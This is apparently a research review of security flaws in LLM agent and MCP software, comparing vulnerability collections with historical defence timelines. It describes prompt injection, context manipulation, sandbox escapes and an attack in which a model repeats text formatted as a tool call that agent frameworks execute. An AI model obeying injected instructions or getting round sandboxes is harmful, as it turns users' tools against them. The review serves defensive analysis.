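*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub's database of security advisories, the notices that software projects publish about their flaws. It counted the CWE labels already attached to 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned terms such as "llm", "langchain" or "mcp". Code injection was the most common, with 24 labels, followed by command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. The study found no new kind of coding mistake specific to language-model software. The search also picked up 35 advisories for packages that have little to do with language models.

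Two teams collected flaws in MCP software up to February 2026. He et al. started with 119 CVE records and kept 24 after removing those in which "MCP" meant something else, such as a part of the Linux kernel. Command injection, remote code execution and path traversal made up two thirds of the 24. Shi et al. combined 35 CVEs with 18 flaws they found in GitHub discussions, and just over half of the total were command injection.

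Two studies collected flaws from OpenClaw specifically. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted its 470 advisories by the component that contained the flaw. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, studied reports from users and developers. They used language models to narrow more than 25,000 Reddit posts to 1,218, then read those and kept 162. They added 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page and assigned 521 CWE labels to the reports.

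Other researchers searched for flaws themselves. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's *Bad Vibes*, presented at Black Hat Asia 2026, covers more than 80 flaws they had reported to the makers of coding agents. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) ran the tools of 273 MCP servers with hostile inputs and confirmed 253 flaws by hand. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned the source code of 222 Python MCP servers without running it.

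| Collection | What it counts | Period | Most common results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues | CWE labels on 295 GitHub advisories | January 2025 to January 2026 | Code injection (24 labels), command injection (22), deserialization (22) |
| He and colleagues | 24 CVEs in MCP servers, clients and toolkits | January 2025 to February 2026 | Command injection 29%, path traversal 21%, remote code execution 17% |
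| Shi and colleagues | 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers | To February 2026 | Command injection 51%, path traversal 17%, unauthorized access 11% |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | 470 OpenClaw advisories, by component | 31 January to 15 April 2026 | Gateway 26%, messaging connections 25%, command filter 16% |
| Akhond and colleagues | 521 CWE labels on 342 reports about OpenClaw | Reddit posts from January to July 2026 | Access control 35%, data exposure 18%, injection 17% |
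| Ashkenazi and Tsukerman | 82 reports to makers of coding agents | Presented in 2026 | File access 52%, command injection 32%, sandbox escapes 16% |
| Ananto and colleagues | 253 confirmed flaws in MCP servers | Published October 2026 | Reflected output 45%, path traversal 25%, log injection 23% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 15,962 unconfirmed scanner findings | Code downloaded in January 2026 | Missing authorization 30%, data exposure 16%, missing authentication 15% |

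### Why the rankings disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from deciding which records to include. He et al. and Shi et al. ran almost the same search and found 119 and 116 records, respectively. But He et al. kept only 11 flaws in MCP servers, alongside 13 in clients and toolkits, whereas Shi et al. kept 35 CVEs in servers alone. Path traversal outnumbers command injection five to two among He et al.'s 11 server flaws, but command injection leads 27 to 9 in Shi et al.'s full set. A forecaster who had read only one of the papers could have been wrong about which class is more common in MCP servers, and it isn't obvious which paper that would be.

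The OpenClaw percentages can't be compared directly with any of the others because they group flaws by component rather than by vulnerability class. The messaging connections, for example, had several kinds of flaws. In an earlier subset from February, 23 of the 35 advisories for this component concerned failures to establish who was sending a message. Those are access-control failures, so the advisories and the user reports agree more than they appear to in the table.

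The proportions also depend on how many labels each report gets. Akhond and colleagues gave the Reddit posts about two labels each and the GitHub issues about one. One post described an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted passwords and missing logs, and got a label for each. As a result, Reddit supplied 63% of the labels but only 47% of the reports. People who install software can easily notice an open gateway, but few will notice that a developer forgot to escape a string. This probably pushes access control up the ranking and injection down. The researchers also did not confirm that each reported problem was exploitable.

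The class counts in *ToFu* depend partly on which checks were run. The largest class, with 115 flaws, is reflected output, in which a tool returns hostile text unchanged. The text can run as a script if a web page later displays it. Ananto and colleagues added the check for this class partway through development, after one run revealed flaws that no existing check covered. Without this class, path traversal would be the largest, with 64 of the remaining 138 flaws. In another experiment, the researchers stopped using a language model to choose the checks for each tool, and suspected path-traversal flaws on the same servers fell from about 100 to zero.

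*ToFu* found only three command injections, far fewer than the 27 in Shi's collection, partly because the reviewers didn't count a tool as flawed for running commands if that was its purpose. The software that watched for commands being run also worked only on Python servers, and many servers were never properly tested because they needed an account or a database that the researchers didn't have. For comparison, Ananto and colleagues had the model Claude Sonnet 5 review the same 273 servers. It flagged 119 and *ToFu* flagged 118, but only 71 servers were on both lists.

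Kumar and colleagues' count needs even more caution. Their scanner can produce a finding for each place where a permission check seems to be missing, including in servers that run only on their owner's laptop. In *ToFu*, the 508 suspected flaws came from running the tools, and human reviewers still found that 103 of them were not vulnerabilities. Nobody reviewed Kumar and colleagues' 15,962 findings in this way.

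Only about a fifth of the flaws in the Black Hat talk had received a CVE number, even counting numbers reserved but not yet public. (The slides for each category add up to 82 reports and 17 CVEs, while the closing slide lists "81+" and 18.) Claude Code had 14 reports and three CVEs, and OpenAI's Codex had ten reports and no CVEs. The much smaller Cline had two reports and two CVEs. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say that most of the big companies fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. CVE counts would therefore be nearly useless for ranking the security of coding agents.

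The gap between reports and CVEs affects vulnerability classes as well as products. Sandbox escapes made up 16% of the reports but only one of the 17 CVEs, so anyone forecasting from CVE records alone would expect too few sandbox escapes.

Finally, the ranking can change within weeks. In February 2026, OpenClaw's command filter had the most advisories of any component, 24% of the total. By mid-April it had fallen to third, with 16%, although its count rose from 46 to 77. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 published OpenClaw advisories by 15 May, so the April percentages may have been out of date a month later.

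### How far 24 records can go

The statement that two thirds of MCP vulnerabilities are command injection, remote code execution or path traversal rests on 16 records out of 24. To see how uncertain it is, suppose for a moment that the 24 were a random sample from a much larger set of MCP flaws. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the true share, where *x* is the number of matching records and *n* is the total:

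(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

With *x* = 16 and *n* = 24, the interval is (17.92 ± 4.92) / 27.84, so the three types together could plausibly make up anywhere from about 47% to 82% of all MCP flaws.

The real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Five of the 16 came from two products, Anthropic's mcp-server-git and a code generator called Orval. Three similar mistakes found by one researcher in one product are weaker evidence about MCP in general than three mistakes in unrelated products. The formula also doesn't account for flaws that nobody reported or that never got a CVE.

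The closest equivalent in Shi's collection is 38 of 53, or 72%, with a range of 58% to 82%. This is some evidence that the three types are common among reported MCP flaws, but it is weaker than it looks because the two teams drew on many of the same records. *ToFu* confirmed far more flaws than either team collected, and command injection and path traversal together made up only 26% of them, well outside both ranges. The ranges apply only if the same kind of people keep reporting the same kind of flaw, so they don't account for a change of method.

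The 24 records can't show a trend either, because 20 of them give only a year as their disclosure date and the dataset assigns those to January by default.

### Have agents produced a new class?

Shifat and colleagues conclude that language-model software inherits established weaknesses and introduces no new ones. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the labels come from an existing catalogue, CWE. According to *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), analysts can choose from 842 CWE entries. New kinds of flaw start out under older or broader labels, so a count of the labels would show mostly familiar weaknesses even if many of the flaws were new. CWE has had an entry for prompt injection since 2024, but it isn't among the ten most common labels in the study.

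The labels also leave out the model's part in an attack. One advisory concerns spacy-llm, a package that adds language models to text-processing software. Its label, code injection, correctly describes the coding mistake but doesn't record that an attacker could reach it through prompt templates and text the model had generated.

Shifat and colleagues recognised this problem and recoded a random sample of 100 advisories whose packages were connected, or possibly connected, with language models. Two people independently sorted these using a list of ten risks in language-model applications, published by OWASP, a non-profit that produces security guidance. They could place an advisory under several risks. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

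Supply-chain problems were the most common, with 44 advisories. Excessive agency (giving a model too much freedom or too many permissions) had 20, and prompt injection had 18. Sensitive information disclosure and uncontrolled use of resources had 17 each. In seven advisories, a prompt injection led to output that the software failed to check, and then to an action the model should not have been able to take. None of this appears in the CWE labels, which for prompt injection were most often command injection and cross-site scripting.

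OWASP's supply-chain category covers any risk from compromised tools or dependencies, and GitHub advisories are mostly about packages that other software depends on, so the 44 supply-chain advisories don't mean that 44% of the flaws involved malicious add-ons. Nine of the 44 had the ordinary label for OS command injection.

Prompt injection, unchecked output and excessive agency are the three risks that most clearly need a model. About 29 of the 100 advisories had at least one of them, after allowing for overlaps. This puts the share of model-mediated recurrence at roughly 29%, with a 95% range of about 21% to 38%. Most of the rest were probably conventional. The estimate depends on two people's reading of short advisories, but no other collection comes as close to separating model-mediated flaws from conventional ones.

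The second coding deals well with the omission of the model's role. It does much less to test for a new vulnerability class, because OWASP's ten risks are also a fixed list, and anything that doesn't fit is only labeled "miscellaneous".

Suwansathit and colleagues take the other side of the dispute. They describe an attack stage called context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model treats as true to make it request harmful actions. They say this stage has no equivalent in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics. Akhond and colleagues likewise describe six mechanisms that they think CWE doesn't capture, such as the loss of any boundary between instructions and data, and third-party skills that inherit the agent's trust.

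ATT&CK lists the steps attackers take, not the conditions that make a flaw possible, so a gap in it is not evidence of a new vulnerability class. Prompt injection meets both of the older conditions for injection, and Kumar and colleagues relate it to CWE-441, an existing entry for confused deputies. Attacks that change what a decision-maker believes are also old, although the decision-maker used to be a person.

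Attacks that look new often meet old conditions. Ananto and colleagues describe one in which an attacker asks a model to repeat, word for word, text formatted as a tool call, which the agent framework then runs. This worked on all six frameworks they tried. The attack needs a language model, but the flaw is that an ordinary parser accepts untrusted text as a command, which is injection again. One of Akhond's six mechanisms is an agent that wastes resources on its own. In their example, an agent got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Programs have always been able to get stuck in loops, but their owners weren't usually charged for each repetition.

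Data poisoning is perhaps a better candidate for a new class, because the attacker changes a component's behavior by changing what it learned from. Seven of the 100 advisories fell under this risk, but four of those were labeled as unsafe deserialization, and researchers had already demonstrated attacks on spam filters' training data in the 2000s.

The claim that nothing is new therefore holds up fairly well for vulnerability classes. The comparison of conditions is the main support for it, and the CWE counts add only slightly. The claim doesn't extend to remedies, since nobody has an equivalent of the parameterised query for a model. It would be wrong if someone documented an agent flaw whose conditions matched no older class, without stretching the definition of a class until it matched everything.

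### The classes that turned up often

Injection in ordinary code was the safest prediction. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) gives the labels for a reference set of 13,199 GitHub advisories, which can be used to check whether such injection is unusually common. Code injection accounts for 3.5% of the reference set and 8.1% of Shifat's 295, where the 95% range is roughly 6% to 12%, so it was more than twice as common in software connected with language models. Path traversal (6.1% against 7.4%) and cross-site scripting (6.4% against 7.6%) were about as common as elsewhere. A forecaster who had used the general rates for those two classes would have done well, although the two sets may not cover the same months.

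Path errors rank near the top of almost every collection whose methods could have found them. They are the second most common type in all three MCP collections of reported or confirmed flaws, and they probably account for much of the file-access category in the Black Hat talk. Because the methods differ so much, this agreement is better evidence that path errors are common than any single percentage.

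Filter mismatches were common in products that run commands, but the labels make them hard to recognize. Most of the talk's examples of "command injection" are filter mismatches, as are many of the flaws in the 77 advisories for OpenClaw's command filter. A forecaster who predicted ordinary shell injection would get credit for these flaws under a loose scoring rule.

Open services and missing permission checks are the most common problems in both the user reports and the scanner findings, yet they are scarce in the advisories. Neither missing nor incorrect authorization reached the top ten labels in Shifat's collection, so each had at most 11 advisories. At the general rates, 295 advisories would include about 16 for missing authorization and 18 for incorrect authorization. Many of these packages are building blocks whose makers leave such checks to whoever builds the finished product, and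 a badly configured installation doesn't normally get an advisory. The low counts therefore probably don't mean that agent developers are unusually careful about authorization. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet, most of which lacked credentials under OAuth, a standard system for granting access. The study itself tested 414 such servers, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received GitHub advisories.

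The list of expected classes also omitted resource exhaustion. Three of the ten most common labels in Shifat's collection describe flaws that exhaust a program's time, memory or other resources, and together these labels appear 37 times. One of the 24 CVEs from He and colleagues is also a flaw of this kind. Resource exhaustion is an old and well-documented problem, so a forecaster who started from the CVE records would have included it, but one who started from the famous attacks could easily have overlooked it, because slowing a server down attracts less attention than taking it over.

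### The classes that seem rare

**Check-to-use races** hardly appear in any of these collections, mostly because few of the methods could have found them. *ToFu* tries one input at a time, and Ananto and colleagues say that file races are better suited to source code analysis. The Black Hat talk describes a race in how a coding agent checked links, but counts it as a sandbox escape. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, which reviewed 39 papers, identifies a "vocabulary gap" between work on these races and work on MCP.

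Confused deputies pose a different problem because analysts usually file them under something else, so a count of CWE-441, the confused deputy label, would be of little use to a forecaster. Server-side request forgery, the form with the clearest label, accounts for three of Shi's 53 flaws and seven of *ToFu*'s 253. The 20 advisories for excessive agency probably include many more deputies, but their most common CWE label was command injection. Kumar's scoring system gives CWE-441 a risk of 5 out of 100 because it relies on general information in MITRE's catalogues, which Kumar and coauthors warn can understate the danger.

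How common prompt injection appears depends on how advisories are classified. Only 11 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories (2.3%) were assigned to the component that holds the model's context, compared with 18% of the advisories in Shifat's second coding. Suwansathit and colleagues classified each OpenClaw advisory by where the vulnerable operation happened, so an injected instruction that led to a bad tool call could be counted under the tool. According to Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, vendors also disagree about whether a prompt injection that leads an agent to run a command is a serious flaw. Because models failed so often in direct tests, the 2.3% reflects how flaws are filed more than how much risk prompt injection poses.

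SQL injection is harder to judge. It accounts for 11 labels in Shifat's collection and two of Shi's flaws. *ToFu* confirmed none, although about a fifth of the Python projects it drew on contained database commands. This may be because MCP server developers have learned to use parameterised queries, or because servers that needed a working database often failed to run in the tests. Kumar's scanner reported more than 1,000 possible cases, but someone would have to check a sample by hand to find out whether they are real.

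Memory corruption is the only class that was predicted to be rare. No memory error appears in Shifat's top ten or among the confirmed flaws in MCP servers. This fits the prediction for frameworks written in Python and TypeScript, but it is weak evidence because *ToFu* covered only Python and JavaScript, and 258 of the 295 advisories came from the main package registries for those two languages. The prediction that native components would still have such flaws remains largely untested, because none of the eight collections focuses on the software that runs the models.

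## Measuring how quickly defences followed

None of the collections from 2025 and 2026 covers enough time to show whether a vulnerability class is declining in agents. Older classes have longer records, but the measured time to a defence depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

### Four dates for each class

The first date is when someone publicly described the flaw. The second is when a remedy appeared that let an informed developer prevent the flaw without giving up the feature. The third is when that remedy was turned on by default. The last is when a consistent measure of the flaw, such as the number of reports or attacks, fell and stayed lower.

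SQL injection shows why "time to defence" means little unless it is clear which two of these dates it spans. Java programmers had a remedy, parameterised queries, from 1997, before *Phrack* described the attack in December 1998. Attacks peaked around 2010, about 12 years after that description. SQL injection still ranked second in MITRE's 2025 list of reported weaknesses, so the time from description until it is rarely reported is already more than 25 years.

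The table gives approximate dates for eight classes. In the last one, cloud metadata theft, an attacker uses server-side request forgery to make a cloud server fetch its own credentials from an internal address.

| Class | First public description | First workable remedy | Remedy on by default | Measurable decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone control tones | 1971, a magazine article on blue boxes | 1976, separate signalling links | 1980s, line by line | 1980s |
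| Buffer overflows | 1972, a US Air Force study | 1998, stack protection for C programs | 2004, Windows XP Service Pack 2 | Android from 2019; none in general |
| SQL injection | 1998 | By 1997, parameterised queries | No single date | Attacks, after about 2010 |
| Cross-site scripting | 2000 | 2000, encoding | 2008 in Django, 2010 in Rails | Google from 2018; none in general |
| Cross-site request forgery | 2001 | By 2004, secret values in forms | 2007 in Rails, 2020 in Chrome | By 2017, disputed |
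| Unix file races | By 1993 | By 1993, for temporary files | 2010, Ubuntu's shared folders | None measured |
| Office macros | 1995 | 1999, Word blocks unsigned macros | 1999, loosened in 2007; 2022 for internet files | 2022 |
| Cloud metadata theft | 2014 | 2019, Amazon's session tokens | 2024, new types of Amazon server | None measured |

Django and Rails are toolkits for building websites. Several dates are debatable. *CORSICA* (2020) traces cross-site request forgery to the 1990s, although Peter Watkins named it only in 2001. Check-to-use races in general were public by the mid-1970s, and counting from then would add almost two decades to the interval in the Unix row.

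Subtracting the years gives these intervals from the first description:

| Class | Years to a remedy | Years to a default | Years to a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone control tones | 5 | 9 to 18 | 9 to 18 |
| Buffer overflows | 26 | 32 | 54 so far |
| SQL injection | Less than 0 | No date | 12 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0 | 8 or 10 | 26 so far |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3 or less | 6 or 19 | 16 |
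| Unix file races | About 0 | 17 | 33 so far |
| Office macros | 4 | 4 or 27 | 27 |
| Cloud metadata theft | 5 | 10 | 12 so far |

For the seven classes with a default date, the median wait is about 10 years to the earliest default and about 17 to the latest. Neither figure is a base rate for flaws in general, because these classes are famous partly for having lasted so long.

### Classes with no end date

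Averaging only the classes that have declined makes defences look faster than they were. With 1985 as the date for the telephone tones, the four classes that have declined took 14, 12, 16 and 27 years, an average of about 17. The other four have already lasted 54, 26, 33 and 12 years. If all four began to decline tomorrow, the average for all eight would be about 24 years, and it will be higher if they don't.

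Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored, because only their minimum duration is known. Leaving them out biases the sample towards quick cases, just as asking only graduates how long their degrees took leaves out everyone still studying. For some of the unfinished cases here, though, nobody has measured whether a decline occurred. Unix file races, for example, may well have become rarer since 2010.

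### Memory safety

Stack protection, which the StackGuard project published for C programs in 1998, places a secret value between a function's data and its return address. An overflow like the one in *fingerd* changes that value before it reaches the return address, and the program stops. Address randomization, which the PaX project built for Linux in 2001, loads parts of a program at unpredictable positions, so an attacker doesn't know where to redirect the program. Microsoft shipped Windows with stack protection in 2004 and with address randomization in 2007.

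Both defences make attacks harder, but neither adds the missing boundary check. An overflow that changes a neighbouring variable may never reach the return address, and a second flaw can reveal where the program's parts are in memory. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025) ranks use-after-free (using memory the program has already released) second and out-of-bounds writes third, with 26 exploited vulnerabilities between them. Attackers were still exploiting this class after the defences had been on by default for about two decades.

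Around 2019, Android's developers instead began writing more new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors, and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share then fell below 20%. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

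Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. The decline was possible because old code tends to have fewer undiscovered flaws than new code. If flaws survive for an average of *λ* years, the share remaining after *t* years is roughly

*e*^(−*t*/*λ*)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, the figure Google used in a simulation, new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A broader study of open-source software implies a ratio of 3.4, or an average lifetime of about 4.1 years. At these rates, once developers stop adding flaws, the number left would halve every 1.7 to 2.8 years. This assumes people keep finding and fixing them, so it doesn't apply to an abandoned MCP server.

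Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. In roughly five million lines of Rust, the main memory-safe replacement, developers had found one potential vulnerability, which they fixed before release. Because this rate rests on a single case, the true rate could plausibly be about five times higher, which would still be around 900 times lower than for C and C++. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, because Rust code is newer and people have had less time to search it for flaws. The older defences were still useful, since protected gaps between blocks of memory would have made this flaw unexploitable.

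Memory-safe languages existed throughout the 47 years between the first description and Android's change, but most were too slow or gave too little control for the core of an operating system, so the delay doesn't show that developers ignored a good remedy. Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015, removed much of this disadvantage. Vander Stoep also reports that Rust changes spend 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. A remedy that makes developers' work easier is much more likely to spread than one that makes the product less useful, as CaMeL currently does.

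### Cross-site request forgery

OWASP added cross-site request forgery to its list of leading web risks in 2007, when it had no data on how common the flaw was. OWASP (2017) estimated that nearly every application had the flaw in 2007 and fewer than 5% had it by 2017. It credited web frameworks that automatically add secret values to forms, and dropped the flaw from the list.

The 2007 figure comes from memory, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In Dark Reading's *New OWASP Top 10 List Includes Three New Web Vulns*, Jeremiah Grossman objected that the flaw was still common in older applications, which lack the frameworks' protection, and that its removal partly reflected biased data. The flaw still ranked third in MITRE's 2025 list. Both lists can be accurate because OWASP counted affected applications while MITRE counts reports, particularly if new reports come mostly from small plugins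 that few people use.

Browsers added a second defence, the SameSite setting, which a website can put on a cookie to tell the browser whether to send it with requests from other sites. Google introduced the setting in Chrome in 2016, but sites had to opt in. In January 2020, Compagna, Jonker and colleagues found that 96% of the cookies set by the visited sites themselves still didn't specify it (*A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies*).

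On 17 February 2020, Chrome began withholding cookies with no SameSite attribute from most requests made by other sites by default. Chromium Blog's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) announced a pause in April because of the pandemic. The rollout resumed in July, and on 11 August Google raised the target to all users of stable Chrome versions from 80 onward, according to Chromium's log. The new default protected far more cookies in those six months, including the pause, than sites had protected in four years of voluntary adoption.

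Khodayari and Pellegrino found in *The State of the SameSite* that the change broke about 19% of the functions that relied on requests between sites and had no explicit setting. More than three-quarters of these served advertisements. Chrome made a two-minute exception for new cookies to keep some login systems working, and attackers could exploit that exception.

The new default also left some requests exposed. Browsers still send the cookies when someone follows an ordinary link, so that they don't arrive logged out. Following a link should not change anything on a site, but Khodayari and Pellegrino found that 721 of 6,951 state-changing requests on the top 1,000 sites used GET, the method browsers use for links. They confirmed working forgeries in 2.6% of those. Compagna and colleagues tested 20 sites that had turned the protection off for their login cookies and found forgery flaws on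 nine.

By March 2021, only 18.94% of the top 500,000 sites had chosen any SameSite setting, and some of those had chosen to disable it. But Chrome's change protected sites that had done nothing, so a forecaster who measured protection by counting the sites that had chosen a setting would have missed most of the change's effect.

### Content Security Policy

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser, including rules about which scripts may run. A good policy can stop an injected script even when the site has a cross-site scripting flaw. But each site has to write a policy that blocks the attacker's scripts without blocking its own.

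Spagnuolo and Janc (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, found that attackers could bypass 94.72% of the distinct Content Security Policies they examined. Many sites listed trusted addresses, some of which also hosted something that could run an attacker's code. A site can instead use a nonce, a random value that it generates for each page and attaches to its own scripts, so that an injected script without the nonce won't run.

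Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* counted about 1,400 popular sites with a policy in 2016 and 170,057 in June 2026, or 21% of those that responded. Yet 46.8% of the policies contained a setting called "unsafe-inline", which can let injected scripts run. HTTP Archive's *Security* puts the figure at 92%. The two figures differ mainly because HTTP Archive counted only policies with rules about scripts, while Report URI counted all policies. Many policies do other jobs, such as stopping another site from framing the page, and a policy with no script rules can avoid "unsafe-inline" without protecting against injected scripts.

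The setting is also sometimes harmless, because modern browsers ignore it when the policy includes a nonce. In Report URI's data, 24.7% of policies included a nonce. If all of those also contained "unsafe-inline" as a fallback for old browsers, the setting would take effect in modern browsers in about 22% of all policies. The true share is therefore between 22% and 47%, or lower if some policies apply the setting only to page styles. Report URI sells a service for monitoring these policies, so it has an interest in showing that sites need help, but its counts are specific enough to check.

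Inside Google, the same mechanism worked far better. Google had paid researchers over $1.2 million for cross-site scripting flaws in two years, according to Spagnuolo, Weichselbaum and Ross (2016). Report URI's *Google chose CSP* cites Google figures in which these flaws fell from 30% of the company's bug-bounty payments in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. Weichselbaum's Google slides give 35.6% for 2018, so the starting point is uncertain, but the fall is large either way. These shares also depend on how much Google pays for other flaws.

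CSP accounts for only part of Google's success. The company also built encoding into its page templates and restricted the browser functions that turn text into code, and central teams maintained these protections for thousands of developers. *Safe Coding* attributes the near elimination of both cross-site scripting and SQL injection at Google to this wider approach. Most websites have no central team to do this work, which may matter more than any difference in their CSP policies.

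### Did removing the condition make the difference?

These cases suggest that a vulnerability class declines when the platform removes one of the conditions it depends on, and that telling developers to be careful achieves much less. In the clearest example, the telephone network, AT&T moved its signals to a channel that callers' audio couldn't reach, rather than persuading callers to stop playing tones.

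Defences that need no decision from the user also spread faster. Google offered two-step login to all its users in February 2011 and announced automatic enrolment in October 2021. In an overview of its security work, Google reports that it has since enrolled over 400 million accounts this way. By contrast, *Fetch Me If You Can* (Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues, 2026) studied a defence that Google proposed in 2019 and that all major browsers now support. Browsers label each request with where it came from, but each site has to write the rule that rejects suspicious ones. Only 0.23% of the top million sites appeared to have such a rule. The rules are invisible from outside, so the researchers had to infer them and may have missed some. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the low figure, since Google applied one such rule to more than 500 services and needed exceptions for only 3% of their endpoints.

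Turning a protection on by default does not end a vulnerability class if the underlying condition remains. Memory corruption continued after stack protection became a default. The record for Office macros is mixed. Word blocked unsigned macros by default in 1999, and macro viruses faded. In 2007, Microsoft replaced the block with a warning and a button to enable the macros, and by the mid-2010s criminals were again using them widely. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would block macros in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint counted about two-thirds fewer attachments with macros in June 2022 than in October 2021. Most of that drop came before the new default reached users, as attackers began moving to other file types and continued their attacks.

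SQL injection is the strongest counterexample to the explanation that attacks declined because platforms removed the conditions that allowed them. Attacks declined after about 2010, even though every major database still accepts commands that a programmer has built from a visitor's input. Training, scanning tools and web firewalls may all have helped. Frameworks that write the queries themselves probably helped too, which would partly support the explanation, but only if "platform" includes frameworks that developers can choose not to use.

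If "platform" covers any tool that a developer might adopt, the explanation fits nearly every successful defence and predicts nothing. A stricter definition would include only changes that protect people who take no action themselves. SQL injection and the early decline of cross-site request forgery would then be partial exceptions.

CISA instead attributes the survival of old weaknesses to organisational culture and slow adoption of secure design, according to Help Net Security. The two explanations are compatible, because somebody at Google had to decide to rebuild the templates. But if culture were enough, companies that trained their developers well and kept error-prone tools should have seen similar declines, and none of the cases here shows that. Much of the best evidence comes from Google, which also reviews its code heavily and pays outsiders to find flaws, so we can't use it to isolate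 the effect of the platform.

### Where agents are on the same timeline

| Flaw | First public description | Workable remedy | On by default | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | Partial, from 2025 | No | None measured |
| DNS rebinding against MCP servers | 1996 for the class | Existed before MCP | December 2025, in the TypeScript toolkit | None measured |
| Changed commands that kept their approval in Cursor | 2025 | Ask again after a change | 2025, version 1.3 | None measured |
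| Project settings that run commands | By 2021, in code editors | Existed before coding agents | Not in every agent by September 2026 | None measured |

Prompt injection has gone more than four years without a general remedy, because CaMeL and similar designs cover only tasks that a model can plan in advance. The three web classes in the historical table all had a workable remedy within about three years of their first description. Their later delays came mostly from slow adoption, so those delays are a poor guide to a class that still lacks a general remedy.

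Buffer overflows are a closer match. Defenders spent decades making attacks harder before they had a memory-safe language suited to operating systems, and filters that recognise suspicious prompts resemble those earlier defences. The match isn't exact, because computer scientists already knew how to check array bounds in 1972, whereas nobody has shown how to build a general-purpose model that reliably separates instructions from data.

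Defences against the conventional flaws followed much faster. MCP appeared in November 2024, and its TypeScript toolkit gained default protection against DNS rebinding about 13 months later, partly because the remedy was already known. That interval is useful for estimating how long agent users stay exposed. The protection also came 29 years after the attack was first described, which is a more useful measure of whether designers learn from earlier platforms.

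A vulnerability class can be patched quickly without reaching its third date. The Git-settings flaw came back in Claude Code after a fix, and other companies had to fix their own agents separately. A shared library that blocked commands from untrusted projects would come closer to what the frameworks did against request forgery.

### What could shorten the delays

Some defences can spread faster among agents than they did on the early web, because a few companies supply most of the leading models and coding agents, and many of those products update automatically. A vendor that changes an approval rule can reach most of its users within weeks, as Chrome did with cookies. Automatic updates help less with the thousands of MCP servers that individuals wrote and other people installed, and hardly at all with old copies that nobody updates.

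AI can also write patches, which should shorten the time between a report and a repair. But historically, most of the delay came between finding a remedy and using it by default, and patching individual flaws doesn't change the default. AI could help more by rewriting old code to use a safer interface, which companies have often avoided because of the labour. Ma, Rong and colleagues found that automated repair did worse on flaws that attackers reach through a language model, so the gains will probably be uneven.

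A machine-checked proof covers every case within its stated limits, including attacks that nobody has thought of, so it can rule out a whole vulnerability class in a given piece of code. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found.

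Some of the proofs, however, show only that single-threaded test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. Proofs also require someone to state exactly what the software should do. That is easy for rules such as "this path stays inside the permitted folder" or "no payment runs unless its recipient came from the user", but not for "the agent did what the user meant". Proofs could therefore speed up the defence of agent frameworks, including the interpreter in a system like CaMeL, but they wouldn't make the model itself resist injection.

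### What could lengthen them

The biggest obstacle is the lack of a remedy that leaves ordinary tasks working. If a prompt-injection defence blocks a large share of those tasks, a vendor has a reason to leave it off, especially when competitors do. Chrome could break some advertising because it was already the dominant browser, but a new agent company would find it harder to ship a defence that breaks its customers' main tasks.

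*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the security company Rapid7 on the third quarter of 2026. Among 43 serious vulnerabilities that attackers newly exploited, the average gap between disclosure and exploitation was three days. This average includes only exploited flaws, so it doesn't show that attackers reach most new flaws in three days. Attackers could use 34 of the 43 without logging in or relying on a user's action. AI was a working part of the attack in 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked, and the company's head of intelligence said that the surge in AI-driven discovery had not yet produced a matching surge in exploitation.

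Faster exploitation makes a delay more harmful but not necessarily longer, and it can even push a vendor to act. Amazon released its stronger metadata protection in November 2019, four months after Capital One disclosed a breach in which an attacker had stolen credentials from the metadata service. Researchers had described the technique five years earlier. Amazon took about another five years to turn the protection on by default for new types of server, and existing servers kept their old settings unless their owners changed them.

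## Testing earlier predictions

A prediction published before agents' flaws were known is a fairer test than a comparison made afterward, because its author couldn't adjust it to fit the results. Anyone who already knows the flaws can find an older platform with similar ones.

The table covers six predictions about agents and other language-model software. None came with a rule for deciding whether it had come true, so the tests in the third column were written in December 2026, with some hindsight.

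| Prediction | Date | What would count as success | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
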